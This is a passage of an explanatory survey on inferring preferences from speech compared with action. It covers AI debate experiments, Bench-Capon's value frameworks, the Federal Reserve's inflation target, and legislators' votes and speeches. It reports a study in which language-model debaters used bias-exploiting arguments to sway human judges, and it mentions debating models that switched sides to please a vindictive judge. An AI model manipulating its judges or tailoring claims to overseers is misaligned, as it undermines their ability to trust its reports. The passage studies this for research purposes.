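Debaters also appeal to values such as safety, freedom and fairness, and an observer might hope to infer their priorities from how often they appeal to each. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared these appeals in human and AI debates on 60 topics. The human debates came from Chinese debating competitions. Four general-purpose language models and one specialised debating system each produced a debate on every topic, matching the human debate's sides, number of turns and approximate length.

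A language model extracted the premises from each speech and scored how strongly each appealed to ten basic values, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Human debates | AI debates |
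|---|---|---|
| Values expressed per debate, out of ten | 4.9 | 5.4 to 5.6 |
| Spread of values within a speech (entropy) | 1.25 | 1.47 to 1.55 |
| Stability of a side's values from one speech to the next (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 0.92 to 0.95 |

AI debaters appealed to more values within each speech than human debaters did, but changed them less between speeches. In comparisons that included a human debate, 120 judges from university debating teams, who weren't told which debate was which, chose the human one as having the more focused set of values 74% of the time.

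These numbers describe the arguments, and Li and colleagues explicitly decline to use them to infer the beliefs or moral commitments of the models or the human debaters. The caution is justified because a debater has a reason to use whichever values help its side. A system that writes speeches for and against a curfew may appeal to security in one and freedom in the other. A count of such appeals would reflect the topic and the audience at least as much as the system.

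### What verdicts reveal about the judge

The judge's verdicts are also choices, and usually more direct ones. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) formally models how a person's acceptance of an argument depends on their values. The model lists the arguments in a dispute, records which ones attack which, and labels each with the value it promotes. An audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. For example, two people may agree that higher taxes would promote equality, that lower taxes would promote enterprise, and that both values are good. If one of them favours higher taxes, that person ranks equality above enterprise.

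Another of Bench-Capon's examples shows that only some verdicts reveal a ranking. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the empty house of Carla, another diabetic, and takes some of hers. The dispute has four arguments and two values.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may take the insulin to save his life | Life | None |
| B: Taking it violates Carla's property rights | Property | A |
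| C: Hal must compensate Carla, which leaves her rights intact | Property | B |
| D: Hal need not pay, since nobody should die for being poor | Life | C |

For an audience that ranks life above property, D defeats C. B is then undefeated, but it can't defeat A, because A promotes the more important value. For an audience that ranks property above life, D fails to defeat C, so C defeats B and A again stands. Since both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin, a judge who says so doesn't reveal which value they rank first, but a judge who says that Hal must pay reveals that they rank property first.

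Now suppose someone adds argument E, that Hal is endangering Carla's life by taking her insulin. E promotes life and attacks A. C attacks E, because Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly. If the audience ranks life first, C fails to defeat E, and E defeats A. If it ranks property first, C defeats E, and A survives. The verdict that Hal may save his own life now implies that the audience ranks property above life.

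The inference therefore depends on which arguments the judge had in mind, just as an inference from someone's walk home depends on whether they could have crossed the park. A full transcript helps because it lists many of those arguments, but the judge may have thought of others. The observer must also label each argument with the right value. A judge's decisions can still contradict the model, as choices can contradict revealed preference. For example, if the judge considered only the first four arguments, no ranking of life and property explains rejecting A.

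At best, verdicts of this kind show how the judge ranks values, but not how much more one value matters than another. The judge may not even have had a ranking before the debate. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) describe a dialogue from which preferences between values emerge. If real judges form their preferences this way, a verdict shows what the judge came to favour after hearing these particular arguments, and a different debate might have led to a different ranking.

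### Judges who respond to style

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would accept arguments because they already believed the conclusion. Judges can also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used a style of argument meant to exploit a common bias, such as a tendency to trust longer answers. This side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 participants read one debate and decided who was guilty.

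On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. None of the four biases tested had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers tested only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary attempt.

Speaking order also affected judgments. Participants chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The AI judge used by Carro and colleagues instead favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. An observer who ignored such effects would mistake them for evidence about the judge's values, and a correction that worked for one judge could make the inference worse for another.

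### Evidence the judge can check

Checkable evidence limits what debaters can say. Without it, a judge has to rely on each debater to expose the other's falsehoods. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage usually raised or lowered productivity. Two economists who know every case argue for opposite sides. One has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which and has time to check only four from each.

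Both economists can supply four genuine examples, so the politician learns nothing when they do. But if the politician announces an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names, the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

A more systematic rule is for the politician to announce a random ranking of everything the economists could submit, then favour whoever submits the higher-ranked item. If each economist submitted a single example, the one with 8 of the 40 examples would hold the top-ranked one, and wrongly win, 20% of the time. If each submitted a set of four, the better-supported economist could choose among 35,960 sets and the other among only 70, so the wrong side would win about 0.2% of the time. But the politician recognises 200 historical periods from which examples might come, and so would have to rank about 65 million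 possible sets.

This rule works whether an economist wants a fee, a reputation or better pay for poor workers. The politician learns from the submissions how much evidence each side has, as she wanted, but not why either economist wants to win, because any economist with the same examples and the same wish to win would submit the same set. Requiring checkable evidence also gives an observer a reason not to read too much into an omission, since an economist who leaves out a good argument may have had no evidence for it.

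In a related result, Kovařík and Carey found that the best play in a debate leads to the right answer if the answer depends on at most N checkable facts and each debater can reveal N of them, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant. If each debater can reveal fewer than N facts, this guarantee no longer holds.

Experiments with language models also suggest that debate identifies the truth only under some conditions. In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters trained to win, but it did not rise when a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about computer code and logic puzzles in which one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped only when the critic was better at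 recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. Later rebuttals made no difference to accuracy, so a longer transcript need not contain more evidence about the truth.

### Statements compared with actions

The agent in the two rooms incurs the 0.5 penalty itself when it pushes at the door, but a debater that recommends Bali does not have to go there. The debater's statement affects it only through the verdict and its consequences. The statement is therefore direct evidence of what the debater thinks will persuade the judge, but only indirect evidence, and often none, of the debater's own priorities.

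The observer also knows less about what else the debater could have done. The agent in a room could stay or switch, but a debater could have made countless other statements, and the observer doesn't know which ones it considered.

Any agent may act strategically, but a debater always needs the approval of the judge it is addressing. To infer the debater's goals, an observer needs to model the judge and the opponent as well as the debater. If the model of the judge is wrong, the observer may attribute the judge's values to the debater. This could easily have happened with the debating models that switched sides to suit a vindictive judge.

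One clear advantage of debates is that debaters state reasons. A record of someone's holidays would not show that a passport had ruled out Bali, and a researcher choosing features for a reward function might never think of passports. The researcher can find such features in a transcript, and the judge's reaction gives some idea of their weight. Reasons can also reveal what a debater knows. If Bob mentions the expedited passport service, he probably knows that it exists, which helps an observer separate his goals from his beliefs. A reason that Bob doesn't mention is weaker evidence, because he may know it and think it would hurt his case.

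Stated reasons don't remove the ambiguity about rewards. As with actions, an observer can reduce it by changing the circumstances so that different objectives lead to different behaviour. For example, a debater that wants to win and one that wants the judge to act on its answer behave alike while the judge acts on every verdict. If the judge announces that nobody will act on the next ten verdicts, only the debater that wants to win still has a reason to argue well.

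For example, suppose each debater can choose between a strong case that wins 80% of the time and a weak one that wins 40% of the time. With β = 5 and a value of 1 for success, a debater that wants to win makes the strong case 88% of the time. One that cares only about what the judge does would now choose at random. Making the strong case in nine of the ten debates would therefore be about 39 times as likely for the debater that wants to win. This test works only if the debater believes the announcement, cares about nothing beyond these debates and doesn't argue well out of habit.

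A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that runs inverse reinforcement learning on transcripts of AI debates, though one may exist. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) instead uses debate to construct a reward. One player presents evidence for a proposed decision and another for a baseline decision. The value of this game under the best play measures how justifiable the proposed decision is, and can serve as a reward for training an agent. To study reward inference from debates, researchers could start with debaters trained to pursue different known objectives, then check whether a method recovers those objectives from the transcripts alone.

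## Speeches compared with votes and decisions as evidence of preferences

Central bankers and legislators argue on the record and then make decisions, so researchers can infer their objectives from both their words and their actions. Researchers can't check these inferences against a known answer, because no experimenter chose the objectives. But comparing the two kinds of evidence can show what each leaves out.

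### Inferring the Federal Reserve's aims from interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main interest rate of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Economists usually describe its aims with a loss function, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

L = (π − π*)² + φ(u − u*)²

Here π is inflation, π* is the committee's inflation target, u is the unemployment rate, u* is the unemployment rate that the economy can sustain, and φ is the weight on unemployment. The committee first announced a target, 2%, in January 2012. Many economists assumed it had already been aiming for 2% during the previous decade.

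Earlier studies inferred the loss function from the interest rates that the committee set, or that its members said they wanted. Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, explain that this approach requires precise knowledge of how the committee thinks the economy works. In their simplified model, a higher interest rate lowers economic activity, which then lowers inflation.

Suppose one central bank cares only about inflation and thinks raising its rate by 1 point lowers inflation by 1 point. A second bank gives activity half as much weight as inflation and thinks the same rise lowers inflation by only half a point. If inflation is 1 point too high and would otherwise stay there, both banks raise their rates by 1 point. The first expects this to remove the whole excess, while the second expects it to remove half and stops there because a larger rise would harm activity too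 much. Both banks also raise their rates by 1 point when activity is 1 point above normal, the first only because it expects inflation to follow. An observer who sees only the rates can't tell which bank cares about activity.

Interest rates are also weak evidence of preferences when they can't move. The committee kept its rate close to zero from 2008 to 2015, and would have made the same choice under many different loss functions. Even in ordinary times, it moves the rate in quarter-point steps.

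### Measuring loss from words

Shapiro and Wilson instead estimate the loss function from transcripts of the committee's private meetings. The Federal Reserve publishes these transcripts after about five years. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect everything each member said at a meeting, leaving out very short remarks and those without an economic term.
2. Count the words that appear on lists of 2,355 negative and 354 positive words compiled for financial texts, ignoring any that follow "not". The member's negativity, N, is the share of negative words minus the share of positive ones.
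3. Look up the short-term inflation forecast that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared before the meeting.
4. Fit the equation N = f + δπ² + θπ + other variables + error, where f is a constant for each speaker that allows for habitual pessimists.

If negativity rises in proportion to loss, the part due to inflation is

δ(π − π*)² = δπ² − 2δπ*π + δπ*²

The last term is a constant, so it becomes part of f. The coefficient θ equals −2δπ*, and the target is therefore

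π* = −θ/2δ

The data consist of 1,676 observations from 2000 to 2011, each covering one speaker at one meeting. With inflation as the only variable, θ was −1.145 and δ was 0.458, which gives a target of 1.25%. Adding unemployment, output growth or financial conditions gave targets between 0.9% and 1.7%. The baseline version uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance, and it fits slightly better. Its target can't be calculated directly from the coefficients, so a computer tries every value from 0 to 3% in steps of 0.01. The best fit was 1.55%.

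This method assumes that the committee uses more negative words as its loss increases. The observer doesn't need to know the strength of this relationship, δ, because it cancels out of the formula for the target. The method doesn't require a model of the economy, and it doesn't assume that the committee is rational or sets interest rates well.

But a member who uses gloomy language to persuade colleagues can bias the estimate. Suppose a member's real target is 2%, but to win support for a higher interest rate, the member also sounds more worried as inflation rises. If the member's negativity is (π − 2)² + π, where π is inflation in percent, it is lowest at 1.5%. The method would return that as the target, and more transcripts of the same kind would not correct the error.

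### Checking the target

Fourteen research assistants read 182 of the observations and rated each speaker's tone from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the word counts, compared with 0.14 for a general-purpose word list. This agreement is only moderate, but random errors in the scores would make the estimated target less precise without biasing it. Counting only statements with words such as "I" or "we", which are more likely to express an opinion, also gave a target of 1.55%.

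Members sometimes named the target they wanted, which provides a more direct check. Shapiro and Wilson found 58 such statements. Before 2009, 1.5% was the most popular choice, and Frederic Mishkin made all but one of the statements in favour of 2%. In January 2009, seven of the ten members who named a figure chose 2%. As expected, the method gave a lower target for speakers who had asked for less than 2% than for those who had asked for 2%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

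| Text | Estimated target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts, 2000–2011 | 1.55% | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Speakers who had asked for less than 2% | 1.36% | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Speakers who had asked for 2% | 2.25% | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| Speakers who had named no target | 1.55% | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Published minutes, 2000–2011 | 1.55% | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Published minutes, 2012–2019 | 2.01% | 1.4 to 2.4 |

The last row can be checked against an announced objective, since the committee had adopted the 2% target by then. The estimate is almost exactly 2%, but its interval also includes 1.5%, which weakens this evidence.

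Shapiro and Wilson also checked the target against the committee's decisions by fitting a simple rule in which the interest rate responds to inflation and unemployment. From 2000 to 2008, a target of 1.5% fitted the actual rates better than one of 2%. But the rule also depends on an estimate of the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and an error in that estimate could change which target fits best. The members' statements are therefore the best support for a figure near 1.5%.

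Speech has some of the same limits as action as evidence of preferences. From 2012 to 2015, the staff's inflation forecasts stayed between 1.05% and 1.75%. The transcripts from those years can't show whether members would have been happiest with 2% inflation, because the members never discussed an economy with a rate that high.

The transcripts also don't separate the committee's beliefs from its preferences. Negativity fell when output grew faster or share prices rose, but it had little relation to current unemployment. The committee may care about growth and share prices for their own sake, or it may treat them as signs of future unemployment. Shapiro and Wilson find some support for the first explanation, because growth still had a stronger effect than unemployment when they used longer forecasts. But the second also has some support, because unemployment had no significant effect in the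 baseline but did have one when the forecasts extended a year ahead.

### Speaking for the record

When Shapiro and Wilson applied the method to members' public speeches, they estimated an inflation target slightly above 2%. They suggest that policymakers may express less concern about inflation in public than in private. If so, an observer with only the speeches would have confirmed the conventional view of the target and missed the greater concern that members expressed in private.

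Meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) became less private in 1993, when members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts and would publish them after a delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest rate proposals. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones. They found that publication made newer members better prepared but also more inclined to conform. Based on a measure of members' influence on the discussion, the benefit from preparation was probably larger than the harm from conformity.

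The change may have improved the committee's discussions, but conformity makes a transcript worse evidence of what each member wants. The estimates for 2000 to 2011 all come from meetings where members knew the public would eventually read their words. If members held back their disagreements, their real targets were further apart than the transcripts suggest.

### Ideal points from votes

Political scientists often summarise a legislator's preferences as an ideal point, which is the position of the legislator's favourite policy on a scale such as left to right. The usual way to estimate ideal points is from roll-call votes, in which the parliament records how each member voted. Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic (2017), in *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text*, assume that the value of a policy to a legislator falls with the square of its distance from the legislator's ideal point,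 x. If the existing policy is at z₀ and a proposal is at z₁, the advantage of the proposal is

½(x − z₀)² − ½(x − z₁)² = (z₁ − z₀)x − ½(z₁² − z₀²)

The legislator votes for the proposal if this advantage plus a random error is positive. Suppose the existing policy is at 0, the proposal is at 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. A legislator at 0.8 then has an advantage of 0.3 from the proposal and votes for it 62% of the time.

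The right-hand side has the form gx + b, where g and b depend only on the two policies. Doubling every x and halving every g would leave all the votes unchanged. So would reversing the sign of every x and every g, which swaps left and right. Adding a constant to every x would also leave the votes unchanged if each b were adjusted to compensate.

Researchers usually fix the zero point and scale by setting the average and spread of the ideal points. They can fix the direction by naming a legislator whose side they already know. Luján, Schmidt and Moraes (2023), in *Estimating Parties' Policy Positions in Uruguay*, used José Mujica, a left-wing legislator who later became president, for 2000 to 2005. The direction has to be fixed this way because the data alone don't determine it, just as an observer can't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative.

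Even with the scale fixed, the ideal points may not describe legislators' own preferences. In many parliaments, party leaders expect members to vote together. If members vote out of loyalty for a bill they dislike, the model places them closer to their party than their own views are. This is another case of misspecification, and more votes under the same discipline would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

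### Positions from speeches

Party leaders may tolerate a critical speech from a member who still votes with the party, so speeches might show differences that votes conceal. A widely used method called Wordfish estimates positions from word counts. It assumes that the expected number of times a legislator uses a word is

exp(ν + λ + κψ)

where ν depends on how much the legislator says, λ on how common the word is, and ψ is the legislator's position. The number κ measures how closely use of the word depends on position. If κ is 0.7 for a word, a legislator one unit further along the scale uses it about twice as often in a speech of the same length. The method estimates all these numbers together from the speeches. As with votes, reversing the signs of κ and ψ changes nothing.

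A scale estimated from the words in legislators' speeches reflects whatever best explains the differences in word use. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014), in *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Debate Texts on Heterogenous Topics*, argue that language, style and topic all affect word counts more than preferences do. A researcher must therefore hold these constant before treating the scale as a measure of what legislators want.

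*Estimating Intra-Party Preferences* (Schwarz, Traber and Benoit, 2015) compares speeches with votes in a single debate, on nuclear power in the Swiss parliament in 2002 and 2003. The parliament held 66 recorded votes on the legislation, and the researchers analysed 275 German-language speeches by 30 members. Swiss party leaders have little control over who speaks, because any member can propose an amendment and then has five minutes to defend it.

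Positions inferred from votes and those inferred from speeches had a correlation of 0.94. Most of this agreement comes from the wide gap between supporters and opponents of nuclear power, which both methods found. Within the Social Democrats and the Greens, members voted almost identically but spoke quite differently. In the centre-right parties, where members were freer to vote as they liked, the two methods gave similar results.

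The differences in speech followed opinion in the members' home cantons. In a May 2003 referendum, support for phasing out nuclear power ranged from 23% in Aargau, which had three of Switzerland's five reactors, to 52% in the city of Basel. On the same day, voters decided whether to extend a ban on new plants. After controlling for party and voting record, members' speeches were about 0.19 further towards the anti-nuclear end of a scale from roughly −1 to 1 for every 10 percentage points of extra support for the ban in their canton. The members' votes had no significant relation to opinion in their cantons.

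Schwarz and colleagues conclude that legislators vote with their parties but speak to their constituents, which gives an observer a reason to doubt both votes and speeches as evidence of preferences. A member from Basel may have spoken more strongly against nuclear power because she opposed it more strongly, or because she knew that her voters did. Some members may also have seemed moderate only because they answered their opponents' technical and economic arguments in the same vocabulary.

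### Speaking for the government

A legislator's speeches over several years cover many topics, so Lauderdale and Herzog compare speeches only within the same debate. They use Wordfish to place speakers on a separate scale for each of hundreds of debates, so a word can suggest a left-wing position in one debate and a right-wing position in another. A second model then estimates the one position per legislator that best predicts these separate scales, giving little weight to debates that don't fit the general pattern.

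In the Irish parliament, this method mainly separated the government from the opposition. The correlation between a member's position and membership of the governing coalition was about 0.9 in both parliaments studied, which sat between 2002 and 2011. Combining all the speeches before applying Wordfish gave correlations below 0.4. When the Green Party joined the coalition in 2007, its average position moved almost to that of Fianna Fáil, the largest governing party. In the earlier parliament, ministers averaged 1.52 and other members of the governing parties 0.98, on a scale where higher numbers are closer to the government.

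Joining a government is unlikely to have changed the Greens' basic aims so quickly. Their speeches probably changed because they now had to defend the government's decisions, much as a debater argues for an assigned side. Votes in the Irish parliament would not have revealed members' own views, because members of each party almost always vote together. *Measuring political positions from legislative speech* (Lauderdale and Herzog, 2017), the published version of the study, also found a second dimension, which separated established opposition parties from anti-establishment ones.

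US senators have more freedom to vote against their parties. From 1995 to 2014, the correlation between senators' positions in speeches and their positions in votes was 0.41 within parties. The Swiss figure of 0.94 was easier to reach because it includes the gap between parties. The average distance between Republicans and Democrats doubled in speeches over the period but hardly changed in votes. Speeches were least partisan in the month before an election, so senators may have adjusted what they said, or which debates they held, for voters.

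Lauderdale and Herzog also compared 22 women in the Senate with men from the same party and state. The women's speeches were 0.52 further to the left on average, a larger difference than the typical spread within a party, but the average difference in votes was only 0.02. An observer with only one kind of record would therefore reach a conclusion about whether these women and men had different preferences that depended on which record it was. The women may have wanted different policies but faced the same choices and pressures when voting, or they may have wanted similar policies and argued for them differently.

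### Disciplined speech in Brazil and mixed evidence from Uruguay

Legislators aren't always freer from political pressure when they speak than when they vote. Izumi and Medeiros (2021), in *Government and Opposition in Legislative Speechmaking*, classified the sentiment of 64,000 speeches by Brazilian senators and found that the president and party leaders strongly influenced speeches as well as votes. They had expected party leaders to pay less attention to speeches, which come early in the process and don't decide whether a bill passes. They speculate that leaders want to protect the party's image, and that senators use speeches to show leaders and the government where they stand.

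Luján and colleagues found a different pattern in Uruguay between 1985 and 2005. Votes separated the main parties clearly, while speeches showed differences within the parties but hardly any between them. The overall correlation between votes and speeches was only 0.22. It was 0.64 and 0.76 in the two parliamentary terms of the 1990s, when two traditional parties governed in coalition. There was no clear relation in the terms before and after.

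The Uruguayan votes are weak evidence. The study had only 77 usable roll calls, all on presidential vetoes, and the researchers added simulated votes to make the estimation work. They drew these votes to match how each party had voted, so the simulation could not add information about differences between members of the same party. The low correlation may therefore partly reflect poor measurement of individual positions. It does not show that speeches followed the party line as closely as votes did.

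### Combining votes and words

If each source contains some information about preferences, an observer might do better by using both. Kim and colleagues assume that the same ideal point determines how a senator votes and which terms the senator emphasises. In their model, a senator prefers terms that lie close to the senator's own position and suit the topics of the day, but gains less from a term with each repetition. The best amount of emphasis on a term then has the same form as the tendency to vote for a proposal:

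- tendency to vote for a proposal = senator's constant + proposal's constant + Σ a x g
- emphasis on a term = senator's constant + term's constant + Σ a x h

The sums run over the dimensions of disagreement. For each dimension, a is its importance and x is the senator's position. The two equations share the same a and x. The number g describes the proposal and h describes the term. The method estimates the number of dimensions by shrinking the importance of weak ones to zero.

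Speeches contain far more terms than there are votes, so the words could outweigh the votes. The model therefore includes a setting that runs from 0, where only votes determine the positions, to 1, where only words do. Kim and colleagues recommend showing how the results change between these extremes.

The model identified two stable dimensions in data from eight sessions of the US Senate. One was the familiar left-right division. The other came from the speeches and separated party leaders from ordinary senators. When the researchers hid the votes of everyone except the leaders, the model could still recover the other senators' relative positions by comparing their speeches. This shows that speeches can substitute for missing votes in the Senate, but the result might not carry over to a parliament such as Uruguay's, where speeches and votes are less closely related.

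The model assumes that the same preferences produce both votes and speeches. A Swiss Social Democrat who votes with her party but addresses her speeches to voters at home would violate that assumption. A one-dimensional model would have to place her somewhere between the positions implied by her votes and her speeches. Adding a second dimension could let the model fit both, but that dimension might describe her audience instead of anything she wanted. The dimension that separated Senate leaders from other senators may likewise reflect the job of leading a party more than a difference in aims.
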